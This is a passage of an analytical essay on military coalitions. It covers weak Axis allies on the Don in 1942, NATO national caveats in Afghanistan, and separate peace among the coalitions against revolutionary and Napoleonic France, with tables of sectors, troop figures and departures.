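An attacker who can choose where to strike will look for the weakest sector, so the average strength of a front is a poor guide to whether it will hold. Suppose a front has ten sectors of equal length. Strong divisions hold eight of them, each with a strength of 10, and weak divisions hold the other two, each with a strength of 4. The attacker has a mobile force of 25 and needs three times a sector's strength to break through. A strong sector would take 30, more than the attacker has, but a weak one takes only 12. Once through, the attacker can move behind the strong sectors and cut off their supplies.

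| Arrangement | Weakest sector | Force needed | Does a force of 25 break through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak divisions hold two sectors alone | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| The coalition spreads all its strength evenly | 8.8 | 26.4 | No |
| Weak divisions go home and strong ones spread out | 8 | 24 | Yes |

In this example, the weak divisions are worth having only if the coalition doesn't leave them to hold a normal sector alone. It could mix them with strong divisions, give them shorter sectors or keep a mobile reserve behind them. Germany did very little of this on the river Don.

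### The line in November 1942

Germany had asked its allies for more troops early in 1942 because it was short of men. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, 24 Romanian, ten Italian and ten Hungarian divisions were on the Eastern Front by the time of the battle, most of them along the Don. In *Stalingrad, the Turning Point*, the US Army historian Earl Ziemke explains that guarding the Don was not crucial as long as the German offensive kept moving, but the offensive had stopped by November.

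| Army | Position | Soviet attack | What its collapse exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian Third | The Don, north-west of Stalingrad | 19 November 1942 | The Sixth Army's supply lines |
| Romanian Fourth | South of Stalingrad | 20 November 1942 | The Sixth Army's southern flank |
| Italian Eighth | The Don, upstream of the Romanian Third | 16 December 1942 | The airfields supplying the Sixth Army |
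| Hungarian Second | The Don, south of Voronezh | 13 January 1943 | The German Second Army at Voronezh |

The Romanian Third Army had to hold more than 100 miles of front, according to *Operation Blau*, an online history of the campaign. HistoryNet lists nine divisions in that army, or an average of more than 11 miles each even with none in reserve. HistoryNet estimates that the Romanian Fourth Army's front, south of the city, was about 185 miles long. The Hungarians had 250,000 troops for 208 kilometres, according to hi-story lessons' *The Second Hungarian Army Is Decimated at the River Don*. This was about 1,200 per kilometre, and many of those would have been behind the lines.

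The Don should have protected the Romanian Third Army, but Soviet troops held bridgeheads on the Romanian side, including one at Serafimovich that the Sixth Army had failed to clear in July. In October the Third Army's commander, Dumitrescu, proposed a joint attack to remove it. The Germans refused because they could not spare troops from Stalingrad.

The Third Army also had almost nothing that could stop a tank. Its heaviest anti-tank guns were 47 mm, according to *Thrust And Counterthrust*, a chapter from a later history by Ziemke and Magna Bauer. A web page on the *romanian armed forces 1942* reports that in October Germany began to supply each Romanian division with six 75 mm guns. Even if all six had arrived, a division with an 11-mile front would have had about one gun for every two miles.

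The reserve behind the Romanians, the German XXXXVIII Panzer Corps, was only nominally strong. Ziemke reports in *Stalingrad, the Encirclement* that its German division had 46 tanks, 38 of them working, and that its other division, the Romanian 1st Armoured, had 122, of which 101 were captured Czech tanks with 37 mm guns. The Soviets had about 900 tanks around Stalingrad.

Soviet planners knew where the weak sectors were. According to Beevor, in *Stalingrad (Operation Uranus)*, reconnaissance and prisoner interrogations confirmed their original idea of attacking the Romanians on both sides of the Sixth Army. The location also suited the attack, because the Serafimovich bridgehead was only 70 miles from Kalach, where a bridge over the Don led to the Sixth Army's rear. The Soviets might well have attacked these sectors whoever held them.

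### Two allies who could not fight side by side

Hungary and Romania were nearly enemies. In 1940 Germany and Italy had made Romania hand northern Transylvania to Hungary, and both governments still wanted all of Transylvania. Germany therefore kept their armies apart, with the Italian Eighth Army between them on the Don. The historian Richard DiNardo discusses this hostility in *The Dysfunctional Coalition* (1996). *Lessons on Coalition Warfare* (Padre Steve, 2009), a summary of that article, explains that Germany could not count on the two countries to work together. The two supplied 34 of the 44 divisions from Germany's allies, so their dispute limited where Germany could put most of its partners' troops.

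The same rivalry helped bring Romanian troops to the front. Warfare History Network links the Romanian leader Ion Antonescu's decision to send his army deeper into Soviet territory in 1941 to his fears about Transylvania, since Hungarian troops were already advancing beside the Germans. This fits Niou and Zeigler's argument that rivalry makes allies contribute more, but the rivalry also made those contributions harder to combine.

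### Three offensives

On the morning of 19 November, 3,500 Soviet guns and mortars opened fire on the Romanian Third Army. Soviet infantry had broken its line by noon, and tanks began to move through the gaps early that afternoon. The two Soviet armies making the main attack advanced 13 to 14 miles. Beside them, the Soviet Sixty-fifth Army made almost no progress against German divisions but gained about three miles against a Romanian cavalry division.

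The two divisions of the reserve corps failed to make contact with each other. In DiNardo's account, as Padre Steve summarises it, the Romanian armoured division's German liaison officer was wounded, and the division was then destroyed for lack of German support. "Destroyed" seems too strong, since *Stalingrad, Finale*, another chapter by Ziemke and Bauer, places the division in the line in December. But the episode is still a good example of a problem that a purely German corps would not have had.

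South of Stalingrad, the Romanian VI Corps collapsed on 20 November. Hermann Hoth, whose German Fourth Panzer Army included the corps, reported "an indescribable tank panic" and wrote that in many places the Romanians had not resisted at all. Some Romanians fought hard, especially part of a division under General Mihail Lascar on the Don. On 23 November the two Soviet spearheads met behind the German Sixth Army, trapping it. In mid-December it still had 246,000 people to feed, 13,000 of them Romanians.

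Germany began a relief attack on 12 December, and four days later the Soviets struck the Italian Eighth Army. Guidi (2017), in *The Italian Expedition in the Russian Campaign 1941-43*, puts the Soviet force at 370,000 troops, attacking on a 30-mile front and outnumbering the Italians six to one. That ratio must refer to the sector under attack, because the whole Italian force had about 225,000 men, which would make the Soviet advantage only 1.6 to 1. The Soviets achieved the higher ratio by concentrating their troops where they chose to attack.

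The Italians held for three days before two of their corps collapsed. By 20 December there was a hole 100 miles wide in the front, and Soviet troops were heading for the airfields that supplied the Sixth Army. Erich von Manstein, who commanded the German relief operation, had already reported on 19 December that the relief force probably could not get through. On 23 December he told Hitler that he needed at least one of its divisions, and perhaps two, to cover the exposed flank, which meant giving up hope of an early rescue. By Guidi's figures, about half the Italians were dead, missing, wounded or frostbitten by the end of February.

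The Soviets attacked the Hungarians next, in January. Ziemke describes in *The Countermarch* how the first assault swept away the left flank of the Hungarian Second Army, while a Soviet tank army broke through further south. A Hungarian corps and an Italian corps stood between the two attacks. They were not attacked for a day or two, but their front disintegrated once Soviet tanks were behind them. The collapse exposed the German Second Army's flank, and the Soviets encircled two of that army's three corps within days of attacking it.

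### How much was Germany's fault?

The German records make it easy to blame the allied armies. After several Romanian divisions retreated in September, Hoth wrote that even "moderately heavy fire" without an attack would make such troops fall back. His army's war diary, an important source for later historians, may not be fair. Ziemke, who relies on it, calls the Soviet attack that caused the retreat halfhearted, while HistoryNet calls it strong.

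Hoth's report also shows that German commanders had plenty of warning. He recommended giving the Romanians very narrow sectors and placing one German division behind every four of theirs as a "corset stay". By that ratio, the Romanian Third Army would have needed two or three German divisions. Instead, in October, Hitler and the army group commander, Maximilian von Weichs, let the Sixth Army take two infantry divisions from its flank on the Don to fight in Stalingrad. In November they also sent it five combat engineer battalions from divisions on the Don.

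Hitler had worried since mid-August about an attack from around Serafimovich. On 4 November he ordered three divisions from the English Channel coast to form a reserve behind the Italians and Romanians, but they could not arrive before December. Germany's allies were the weakest part of the front, and the German command weakened it further to support the attack on Stalingrad, even though it had already stopped the city's river traffic.

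DiNardo also blames Germany for the allies' poor equipment, because it gave them obsolete captured Czech and French weapons instead of plans for German weapons that Romanian and Hungarian factories could have built. Virtue reports in *Occupation Duty In The Dysfunctional Coalition* that DiNardo holds Germany mostly responsible for the coalition's failures. Guidi, an Italian officer, spreads the blame more widely, citing the Italian government's weak support for the war, the army's poor equipment and military culture, and the lack of trust and coordination between Italian and German commanders.

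Germany was short of modern weapons itself, and its own division in the reserve corps had only 38 working tanks. Giving guns to the Romanians would have meant taking them from elsewhere. But when the enemy can choose where to attack, an extra gun is worth most in the weakest sector, so Germany's shortage is only a partial excuse.

The website Globe at War argues that Germany had enough troops to clear the Don bridgeheads but sent reinforcements to other parts of the front and to North Africa. One defence of this choice is that German intelligence expected the main Soviet attack further north, against Army Group Centre. A very large attack did come there on 25 November, so moving reserves from there to the Don would have been very risky.

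The Romanian collapse led to the encirclement, but Germany did not have to lose the whole army as a result. On 22 and 23 November Friedrich Paulus, the Sixth Army's commander, asked for permission to break out if necessary. Hitler ordered him to stay and promised to supply the army by air.

### Would German divisions have held?

The Soviet Sixty-fifth Army made no progress against German divisions on 19 November, which suggests that Germans would have done better than the Romanians did. But the main attack, with most of the tanks, fell on the Romanians, so the 14-mile advance there was partly due to the attackers' greater strength. The Sixty-fifth Army's three-mile advance against Romanian cavalry is a fairer comparison, though a cavalry division is a poor substitute for an infantry one.

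Operation Mars, the attack on Army Group Centre, is a larger test. As at Stalingrad, the Soviets tried to break through on two sides of a German army, here the Ninth Army near Rzhev, west of Moscow. On the eastern side, a Soviet army lost more than half its tanks by sending them in piecemeal, and a single German panzer corps easily held the sector. On the western side, the Soviets advanced 20 miles in one place and ten in another. The Germans then counter-attacked, surrounded the troops in one of these penetrations, and eventually counted 15,000 Soviet dead and took 5,000 prisoners there.

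So even experienced German divisions could not always keep the Soviets out of their lines. But the Germans facing Operation Mars had armoured reserves to deal with a breakthrough, and the Ninth Army had been preparing for the attack since October. Mars therefore does not show how German divisions would have done on frontages as wide as the Romanians', with a reserve as weak as the XXXXVIII Panzer Corps.

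Some German troops also did badly. In January 1943 panic broke out in the 304th Infantry Division, which lacked training and combat experience. Wray, in a US Army study of German defensive doctrine, found that shortages of men and supplies were among the reasons German commanders on the Eastern Front could not defend in depth as their doctrine required.

German divisions in the Romanians' place would probably have given way too, but more slowly. The Soviets closed the ring in just over four days. On the first evening Weichs ordered four divisions out of the city to meet the attack. With a few more days they might have blocked it, although they were short of fuel.

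Germany did not have enough divisions to try this. The Hungarians, the Italians and the Romanian Third Army held roughly 300 miles of the Don. Covering that line with one division every ten miles would have taken 30 divisions, and to find even three, Hitler had to draw on forces at the English Channel. The realistic alternatives were to stop attacking in Stalingrad or to retreat to a shorter line. Even if Germany had made the Romanian sectors as strong as its own, the Soviets could have looked for the next weakest sector to attack. A weak partner therefore does harm only to the extent that its sector is weaker than the next weakest one.

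### Weak partners in other coalitions

Cranmer and Menninga (2018), in *Coalition Quality and Multinational Dispute Outcomes*, tested statistically whether a coalition's skill, coordination and legitimacy affect its chance of success. They found that past success predicts military success, whether members achieved it alone or with the same partners. More diverse membership, which should make a coalition more legitimate, had only a weak effect, and they take this as a sign that diversity makes cooperation harder.

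A record of success is an ambiguous measure, because states that won may simply have been strong. It can also mislead, as Romanian and German troops had won together in the Crimea only months before their defeat at Stalingrad.

Cranmer and Menninga also found that the elements of quality affect coalitions that start a dispute differently from those that defend. One military reason to expect this is that an attacking coalition can choose which troops lead and which stay back, while a defending one must guard every sector. In 1941, when Germany was choosing where to fight, an Italian corps of 62,000 men helped to encircle Soviet forces at Kiev and to capture the city of Stalino. Once the Soviets could choose where to fight, they targeted a larger Italian army.

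A government deciding whether to accept a weak partner is rarely choosing between coalitions of equal power. Morey's finding that extra non-democratic members lower a coalition's odds at equal power therefore doesn't settle whether to leave weak states out. Without its allies, Germany would have had 44 fewer divisions and no use of Romania's territory or the oil refineries at Ploiești, both of which it could use until Romania changed sides in 1944. DiNardo counts the German work on air defence around Ploiești among the coalition's few successes, along with a winter warfare school run with the Finns.

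Weak partners may also make an intervention look more legitimate, though the weak effect of diversity suggests that this brings little military benefit. Their clearest military use is to hold quiet sectors and free better troops for the main effort. Germany used its allies this way in 1942, which made sense while the Soviets were retreating. The arrangement became dangerous when Germany lost the initiative and left the same armies in place without a proper reserve.

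## NATO in Afghanistan: national limits on allied forces

The commander of NATO's International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan often couldn't move allied troops out of their assigned region because their governments had forbidden it. Germany, by contrast, could order its partners in the Second World War to hold a stretch of the Don. ISAF began in 2001 with the job of securing the capital, Kabul, later came under NATO, and spread across the country in 2005 and 2006. By Morey's definitions it looks like a unified command, since one general led all the forces, but in practice each contingent also answered to its own government.

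### Two chains of command

The coalition's chain of command ran from the ISAF commander through regional commands to the provinces. In a typical province, one country led a Provincial Reconstruction Team, a base of soldiers and civilians responsible for security and aid. Each contingent's senior officer also answered to his own government and usually held what NATO soldiers call the red card, the power to refuse a coalition order on that government's behalf. The United States also ran a separate counter-terrorism mission, Operation Enduring Freedom.

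When the Canadian general Rick Hillier commanded ISAF in 2004, he had little influence over the Canadian troops in Afghanistan, according to *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald 2012). A Canadian colonel commanded them, and Hillier had to call Ottawa to overrule the colonel. The colonel's instructions were so strict that Hillier called the troops "CAN'T BATs," a play on CANBAT, the NATO term for a Canadian battalion, and frequently used other countries' soldiers instead.

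Governments also set limits in advance, known as national caveats. Some contingents could not leave their region, others could fight only defensively, and a few could not operate at night or in snow. The usual figure of 50 to 80 known caveats comes from two senior NATO generals who spoke in 2006 and 2008. No reliable public count by country exists, because many governments keep their rules secret and some caveats were never written down. Even a reliable count would be of little use, because a ban on leaving a region matters far more than a ban on working in snow.

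The danger of these limits became clear in the spring of 2006, when rioters attacked the Norwegian base in Meymana, in the north-west. *NATO at War* (2014), the opening chapter of a book by the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, reports that the Norwegians were outgunned and called for help, but caveats prevented nearby forces, most notably the Germans, from leaving their own areas. The British, who were busy moving into Helmand in the south, eventually sent a relief force, but a senior American general called it "a near thing".

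Other limits caused delays. Until 2005, Canadian officers had to ask Ottawa before any unusually risky operation, and an answer could take 24 hours or more. French officers training an Afghan battalion needed permission from Paris to accompany it to another region. After a prison break in 2008, they arrived about a day late, and Canadian officers said the delay significantly affected an important operation.

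A government could also avoid most requests for dangerous missions by choosing a quiet region. France kept its regular troops in Kabul, where they saw hardly any combat, when the rest of NATO spread out. Germany took charge of the north, and its training teams stayed behind when their Afghan battalions went to fight elsewhere. German officials said NATO had never asked them to rescue allies outside the north, but allied officers disputed this.

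Officers sometimes ignored their governments' limits. Roger Housen, a Belgian colonel, was responsible for collecting heavy weapons from Afghan factions in the Panjshir Valley, but Belgium allowed its troops to work only at ISAF headquarters and Kabul airport. No other country would supply guards, and his defence minister refused to make an exception. Housen took Belgian soldiers anyway, since his government could not find out unless one of them died.

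### Why NATO puts up with it

The American political scientist Nora Bensahel, who has written about why states accept such partners, points out in *International Alliances and Military Effectiveness* (2007) that the United States has fought almost all of its wars alongside other countries. *NATO at War* summarises her earlier work as describing a trade-off between a coalition's political cohesion and its military efficiency.

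NATO decides by consensus, and members supply troops voluntarily. If joining a mission meant accepting every order, reluctant governments would oppose the mission or send no troops. Caveats, the limits governments set on how their troops may be used, bring in more countries and more soldiers, but NATO's commander can do less with each soldier.

Allied troops were useful despite the national limits on them. According to *NATO at War*, the allies supplied about 35,000 troops in late 2009, just over half of ISAF. About 10,000 of them served under tight restrictions, but even without those troops the allies would have added about 25,000. The restricted troops also helped, because the quieter regions still had to be held. When France moved a battalion to Kapisa, east of Kabul, in 2008, American units could leave for the south, where the need was greatest.

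### Which governments imposed tight limits

Saideman and Auerswald rated the restrictions on the 16 contingents with at least 500 soldiers as tight, medium or loose, based mostly on where troops could go and whether they could attack. They relied on press reports, some official documents and about 85 interviews. For their later book, *NATO in Afghanistan*, they drew on more than 250 interviews. The ratings are informed judgements that other researchers might make differently. *Conceptualizing caveats for political research*, a 2018 article, notes that scholars have no agreed definition of a caveat, which makes findings hard to compare.

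The table combines their ratings with the troop and casualty figures in *NATO at War*. The death counts cover 2001 to the end of 2009, and the troop numbers are from late 2009.

| Country | Government | Restrictions | Troops | Deaths | Deaths per 100 troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Coalition | Tight | 510 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Germany | Coalition | Tight | 4,245 | 29 | 0.7 |
| Italy | Coalition | Tight | 2,795 | 20 | 0.7 |
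| Romania | President | Tight | 990 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Spain | Single party | Tight | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | Coalition until 2002, then single party | Tight | 820 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Australia | Coalition until 2007, then single party | Medium | 1,200 | 11 | 0.9 |
| Netherlands | Coalition | Medium | 2,160 | 21 | 1.0 |
| Norway | Coalition | Medium | 600 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Sweden | Coalition | Medium | 430 | 2 | 0.5 |
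| Canada | Mostly minority | Medium, then loose | 2,830 | 138 | 4.9 |
| France | President | Medium, then loose | 3,070 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | Coalition | Loose | 750 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Poland | President | Loose | 2,025 | 16 | 0.8 |
| United Kingdom | Single party | Loose | 9,000 | 245 | 2.7 |
| United States | President | Loose | 31,855 | 947 | 3.0 |

The troop figures are approximate. *Comparing Caveats* gives 45,780 American troops for the same month, and NATO staff admitted that their numbers were inexact. The last column divides nine years of deaths by the number of troops present at one time, so it is only a rough guide to the danger each country accepted.

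Taken together, the tightly restricted contingents lost 0.8 soldiers per 100 and the moderately restricted ones 1.0, while those whose rules were loose by 2009 lost 2.9. The restrictions can't explain the whole gap, because governments that feared casualties also tended to pick safer regions. Spain and Poland don't fit the pattern.

Saideman and Auerswald argue that the restrictions depend on who sets them. In a coalition government, parties that dislike a mission demand conditions before they agree to it, and these conditions become caveats. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can decide without such bargaining. The rules then depend on whether that leader cares more about the mission's outcome or about how the troops behave.

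Their table supports only part of this. They list Turkey with the coalition governments, although its last coalition ended in 2002, before the period they study. They put Australia in the other group, although it had a coalition government until 2007. If the two countries switch groups, one of the eight coalition governments had loose rules by 2009, compared with five of the eight others. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. Three of the eight governments in each group had tight restrictions.

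Public opinion predicts which countries tightly restricted their troops better than Saideman and Auerswald acknowledge. Of the seven countries where support for the war was below 40%, four had tight restrictions, while none of the seven above 40% did. (Saideman and Auerswald had no polls for Belgium or Romania.) They reject public opinion as an explanation because restrictions varied so much among countries where the war was unpopular. Polish troops, for example, had loose rules even though average support in Poland was only 21%. Still, an unpopular war may make tight restrictions likely, even if some countries don't impose them.

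The best evidence for their theory comes from countries that changed their rules. Canadian rules loosened in 2005, when Hillier became head of the armed forces. His predecessor, Ray Henault, wanted to avoid risks after a 1993 scandal in which Canadian soldiers in Somalia beat a prisoner to death. Hillier had served under tight restrictions in the Balkans and hated them. One of his commanders, David Fraser, later said that his dealings with Ottawa were "notification, not approval". In France, the rules loosened after Nicolas Sarkozy, who wanted more influence in NATO, replaced Jacques Chirac as president in 2007. French support for the war was not rising at the time.

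Canada's case is harder to interpret because its army also took on a far more dangerous mission in Kandahar at about that time. A government can hardly require troops in heavy fighting to call home for approval before each patrol. Germany also loosened some of its rules in 2009, after violence spread to the north, with the same defence minister and governing coalition before and after. The members of parliament who oversaw defence were surprised to learn of the change that July.

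### What divided responsibility did on the ground

The stories of rescue and delay show that national control could be dangerous, but not how much harm it did overall. A simple comparison of regions would make caveats appear to bring peace, because the most cautious governments sent their troops to the calmest places.

In *Team Production on the Battlefield*, Fetzer, Vanden Eynde and Wright (2024) partly avoided this problem. They divided the land within 10 kilometres of Afghan province borders into small squares. Using military records from July 2008 to March 2010, they then compared stretches of border within each province where one country was responsible for both sides with stretches where a different country was responsible for each side.

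In an average quarter, insurgents attacked with direct-fire weapons, such as rifles or rocket-propelled grenades, in 7.0% of the squares. Where one country's area of responsibility met another's, the chance of such an attack was 3.2 percentage points higher. The chance of an aid project, which averaged 4.5%, was 2.4 points lower. One likely reason is free riding, since a country that clears insurgents from its side of a border does part of its neighbour's work. Differences in language and rules may also have made joint patrols harder. These borders tended to be on higher ground, which may favour insurgents. Fetzer and colleagues control for elevation, roads and population, but other differences could remain.

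In provinces where one country began running the reconstruction team while another ran the regional command above it, attacks roughly doubled after the split, and the share of residents who thought security was good fell by more than 15 points. This evidence is weak because it rests on eight changes in eight provinces, only five of which introduced a split. Three of those five provinces had also just received their first reconstruction team, and a new foreign base could attract attacks whoever commanded it.

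Neither test measures caveats directly. A border between a British and an American province counts as divided, although both armies had loose rules. The study is better evidence that splitting a country among many armies weakens a coalition, even when every army is willing to fight.

### Leaving one at a time

Three important contingents stopped fighting before the war ended. The Dutch governing coalition broke up in February 2010 over whether to stay, and Dutch troops left the southern province of Uruzgan that summer. Canada's opposition parties could not agree on restrictions for the troops, but parliament set an end date, and Canada moved from combat to training in 2011. France's policy changed again with its president. François Hollande, who defeated Sarkozy in May 2012, brought the last French combat troops home that year, two years before ISAF ended.

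The three had supplied about 8,000 troops in late 2009, or 12% of ISAF. Their departure did not shrink the force at first because the United States was sending far more troops, and ISAF peaked at about 130,000 in 2011. But all three had been fighting in dangerous provinces, while Germany, with its tight restrictions, stayed until 2021. Caveats may have kept some governments in the coalition by limiting their casualties, which would be an example of Bensahel's trade-off. However, Britain also stayed to the end, despite losing more soldiers than any other US ally.

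The mission continued after the Dutch, Canadians and French left, but when the Americans withdrew, the remaining allies left with them. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, promising that American and allied troops would leave within 14 months. Neither the allies nor the Afghan government signed it. According to Aaj News' *The $144bn debacle* (2026), SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, concluded in its final report that the talks sidelined the Afghan government and weakened its institutions. Donald Trump's administration made the agreement and Joe Biden's carried it out. In August 2021 the Afghan government collapsed and the Taliban took Kabul.

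### How much of the defeat was NATO's own doing?

The coalition's defeat by the Taliban, a far poorer and worse-armed enemy, does not prove that coalitions fight badly. The Soviet Union also failed in Afghanistan, even though it had one army under a single chain of command and no coalition partners to consult. It withdrew in 1989 after nine years, and the government it left behind fell in 1992.

A rough calculation suggests that caveats alone did not decide the war. If a soldier under tight restrictions was worth half as much as an unrestricted one, and a soldier under medium restrictions three-quarters as much, the figures in the table imply that caveats would have reduced ISAF's strength in late 2009 by the equivalent of about 6,300 soldiers, or 9%. By 2011 ISAF had almost twice as many troops and still could not defeat the Taliban.

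Caveats probably did more harm earlier, when ISAF was small and a few hundred mobile soldiers could have made a difference. *NATO at War* argues that caveats, together with shortages of troops and equipment, eased the pressure on the insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009. That seems plausible, but the shortages would have existed even without caveats. The same chapter says that the difficulties of fighting together don't fully explain NATO's performance, because the drug trade, Pakistan and the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, also contributed.

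The coalition had problems that removing every caveat would not have solved. The Taliban could get supplies and other support inside Pakistan, and the United States needed Pakistani territory to supply its own war. The *Second Interim Report* (2025) of the Afghanistan War Commission, which the US Congress set up, lists this sanctuary among the issues the commission is examining. It also describes how a narrow mission against al-Qaeda and the Taliban grew into an attempt to build a state. Allied disagreements may have made the aims less coherent, but the report also describes American agencies working at cross purposes.

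The weakness of the Afghan state is the most important explanation for the Taliban's victory in 2021. By then Afghan soldiers had long been doing most of the fighting, and some 66,000 of them died in the war, compared with more than 3,500 NATO troops. Gene Aloise of SIGAR blamed corruption, which he said "weakened the armed forces", according to the Washington Examiner's report on his office's final review. Caveats may have added to the problem, since Afghan battalions sometimes went into battle without their German trainers, but this probably mattered less than the corruption or the sudden loss of American support.

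Official reviews have not yet settled how to divide the blame. The Afghanistan War Commission (2026) reported in August that it had conducted 381 interviews, including some with NATO officials and senior allied officers, but it offered no findings. It lists the cohesion of NATO and the coalition among its themes, and its final report is due in August 2027. A separate Pentagon panel on the withdrawal was still preparing its conclusions in April 2026 (KabulNow, 2026).

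## Separate peace and withdrawal: the coalitions against France and the record since 1816

The Dutch, Canadians and French left Afghanistan in the middle of the war, and the mission continued without them. The coalitions that fought France between 1792 and 1809 held together much less well. In each of the five wars, at least one major member made a separate peace, a settlement with the enemy that left out its partners, and France won all five.

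### Seven wars against France

Historians usually count seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Britain belonged to all of them, while Austria, Prussia and Russia repeatedly joined and left. The table lists the most important departures.

| Coalition | Main members | Who left, and on what terms | Defeat before the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–1797 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Sardinia, the Dutch Republic | Prussia, 1795: let France keep its lands west of the Rhine for the time being, in return for a neutral northern Germany | Setbacks, but nothing decisive |
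| | | Spain, 1795: gave up its part of Hispaniola and recovered the land France had occupied in Spain | Yes |
| | | Sardinia, 1796: gave up Savoy and Nice | Yes |
| | | Austria, 1797: gave up Belgium and Lombardy, and received Venice | Yes |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia, Britain, the Ottoman Empire, Naples | Russia, 1799: took its armies home without a treaty | Yes |
| | | Austria, 1801: accepted its losses of 1797 and the French border on the Rhine | Yes |
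| Third, 1805 | Austria, Russia, Britain, Sweden, Naples | Austria, 1805: gave up Venetia and Tyrol, and paid an indemnity | Yes |
| Fourth, 1806–1807 | Prussia, Russia, Britain, Saxony, Sweden | Saxony, 1806: changed sides, and its ruler became a king | Yes |
| | | Prussia, 1807: lost about half its territory | Yes |
| | | Russia, 1807: lost very little and became France's ally | Yes |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain, with Spain and Portugal | Austria, 1809: lost about 3.5 million subjects and paid an indemnity | Yes |
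| Sixth, 1813–1814 | Russia, Prussia, Britain, Austria, Sweden, Spain, Portugal | No major member | |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia and others | No major member | |

Ten of the eleven departures came after a serious defeat. The exception was Prussia in 1795, which was short of money and more interested in Poland, which it was about to partition with Austria and Russia. Britain had agreed the year before to pay for more than 60,000 Prussian troops, but stopped the payments when the troops did little fighting. The table omits Britain's peace of 1802, made after its main partners had gone, and the Dutch Republic, which France conquered.

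Coalitions won two of these seven wars, but about two in three of the later wars on Morey's list. The seven are not independent tests, because all were fought against France. Britain fought France from 1793 to 1814 with only one break, of about 14 months, so the seven could also be counted as one long war that a coalition eventually won.

France also had allies, so it was not a pure case of a lone state. Spain fought on its side from 1796, Bavaria did in 1805, and about half the army that invaded Russia in 1812 was not French. But after Napoleon took power in 1799, one man ruled France and commanded its army. His partners could not veto his orders, and he could offer an enemy peace without asking anyone.

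### How France split its enemies

In April 1796, in his first campaign as an army commander, Napoleon attacked the point where the Austrian and Sardinian armies met in north-western Italy. The Austrians drew their supplies from Lombardy to the east and the Sardinians from Turin to the north-west, so when the French pushed them back, each army retreated towards its own base and away from the other. Sardinia asked for an armistice within three weeks. Pétain's plan to cover Paris in March 1918 could have separated the French and British armies in much the same way.

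A quarrel with Austria played a larger part in Russia's exit in 1799. Austria moved its main army out of Switzerland before the Russians were ready to replace it, and the French then defeated the weaker Russian force at Zurich. Tsar Paul blamed the Austrians and took his troops home. Here too, defeat came before the exit, but poor cooperation helped cause the defeat.

After 1805 Napoleon relied more on the terms he offered. At Tilsit in July 1807 he negotiated with Russia and Prussia, which had lost the same campaign. Ten weeks earlier they had promised each other not to make peace separately. Napoleon took about half of Prussia's territory but almost none of Russia's, and he gave Russia the Prussian district of Białystok. In return Russia joined his trade embargo against Britain. This was a wedge strategy, an attempt to split an opposing coalition, in this case by offering one member much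 better terms than the other.

### What was different in 1813 and 1814

Four changes could explain why the Sixth Coalition survived: French losses in Russia, a new plan of campaign, British money and a ban on separate peace.

The ban on separate peace is the weakest explanation. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont in March 1814, each promising to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make peace separately. But members of earlier coalitions had made similar promises and broken them. Britain and Prussia agreed in 1793 to lay down their arms only by common consent, and Prussia left two years later. In 1800 Austria accepted £2 million from Britain and promised not to make a separate peace before the end of February 1801, but it signed one on 9 February.

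The allies also had very little time to break the Chaumont promise, because Paris fell on 31 March. The more serious test had come in February, when Napoleon beat parts of the allied armies several times in little more than a week and then wrote to the Austrian emperor, his father-in-law, to propose a settlement. Austria refused even though the treaty did not yet exist. Chaumont may have reassured the four governments about each other, but it seems to have reflected their determination more than it caused it.

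British money mattered more, since Prussia and Russia could hardly have kept such large armies in the field without it. Britain promised them £2 million in June 1813, and at Chaumont it promised £5 million for 1814, which Austria, Prussia and Russia were to share equally. It had also paid for the coalitions that collapsed, so subsidies alone can't explain the difference.

At Trachenberg in Silesia, in July 1813, the allies agreed on a new plan of campaign. Any army Napoleon attacked in person would retreat while the others advanced against his flanks and his subordinates. With this rule, the allies did not have to negotiate in a hurry, and no army had to wonder whether a partner's retreat was a betrayal. Between 23 August and 6 September the allies defeated Napoleon's subordinates four times, but their main army lost when it fought Napoleon himself at Dresden. In October all the armies converged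 on him at Leipzig and won, with more than 300,000 men against about 200,000.

The allies also mixed their troops. Russians and Prussians served in all three main armies, and an Austrian commanded the largest, so no large member had a front to itself from which it could quietly withdraw.

But the plan would probably have failed against the army Napoleon had in 1812. He sent about 600,000 men into Russia, counting reinforcements, and only a small fraction came back fit to fight. He could replace the men more easily than the horses. When he beat the Russians and Prussians twice in May 1813, he had too little cavalry to pursue them, so these defeats did not force either country out of the war the way Jena and Friedland had in 1806 and 1807. Austria joined the coalition that August. The losses in Russia helped hold the coalition together as well as defeat France, because governments that expect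 to win have less reason to make a separate peace.

In 1815 Napoleon tried to separate his enemies once more. He defeated the Prussians at Ligny on 16 June and expected them to retreat east, towards their supplies. They went north instead and stayed close enough to Wellington's army to join it at Waterloo two days later.

### Who abandons a coalition

Napoleon's talents may explain the collapse of five coalitions better than anything coalitions have in common. Weisiger looked for a wider pattern in *Exiting the Coalition* (2016), which covers all coalition members in wars between states from 1816 to 2003. He counts a member as abandoning its partners only if it ends organised fighting when they want it to continue. It need not sign a treaty, so Russia's departure in 1799 would qualify.

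About 20% of members abandoned their partners. The risk that a coalition would lose at least one member was higher, and it grew with the coalition's size. If each member left with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, a coalition of two would lose at least one member 36% of the time and a coalition of five 67% of the time. Departures are not actually independent, because one defeat may drive out several members at once. The same number of departures would then affect fewer coalitions but do more damage to each.

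Weisiger's data cover the fighting by front and over time, so he can check whether losses came before a departure. He finds that members are more likely to leave a coalition if they fight on a separate front from their partners and if they have recently suffered losses. He argues that countries fighting independently are attractive targets for enemy attempts to split the coalition.

The enemy's ability to move troops from a front that has gone quiet does not fully explain why a separate front makes so much difference. Suppose the enemy has 12 divisions and faces two partners, one with 6 and the other with 8. If the partner with 6 leaves, the enemy has 12 divisions against 8, whether the partners were fighting side by side or a thousand miles apart.

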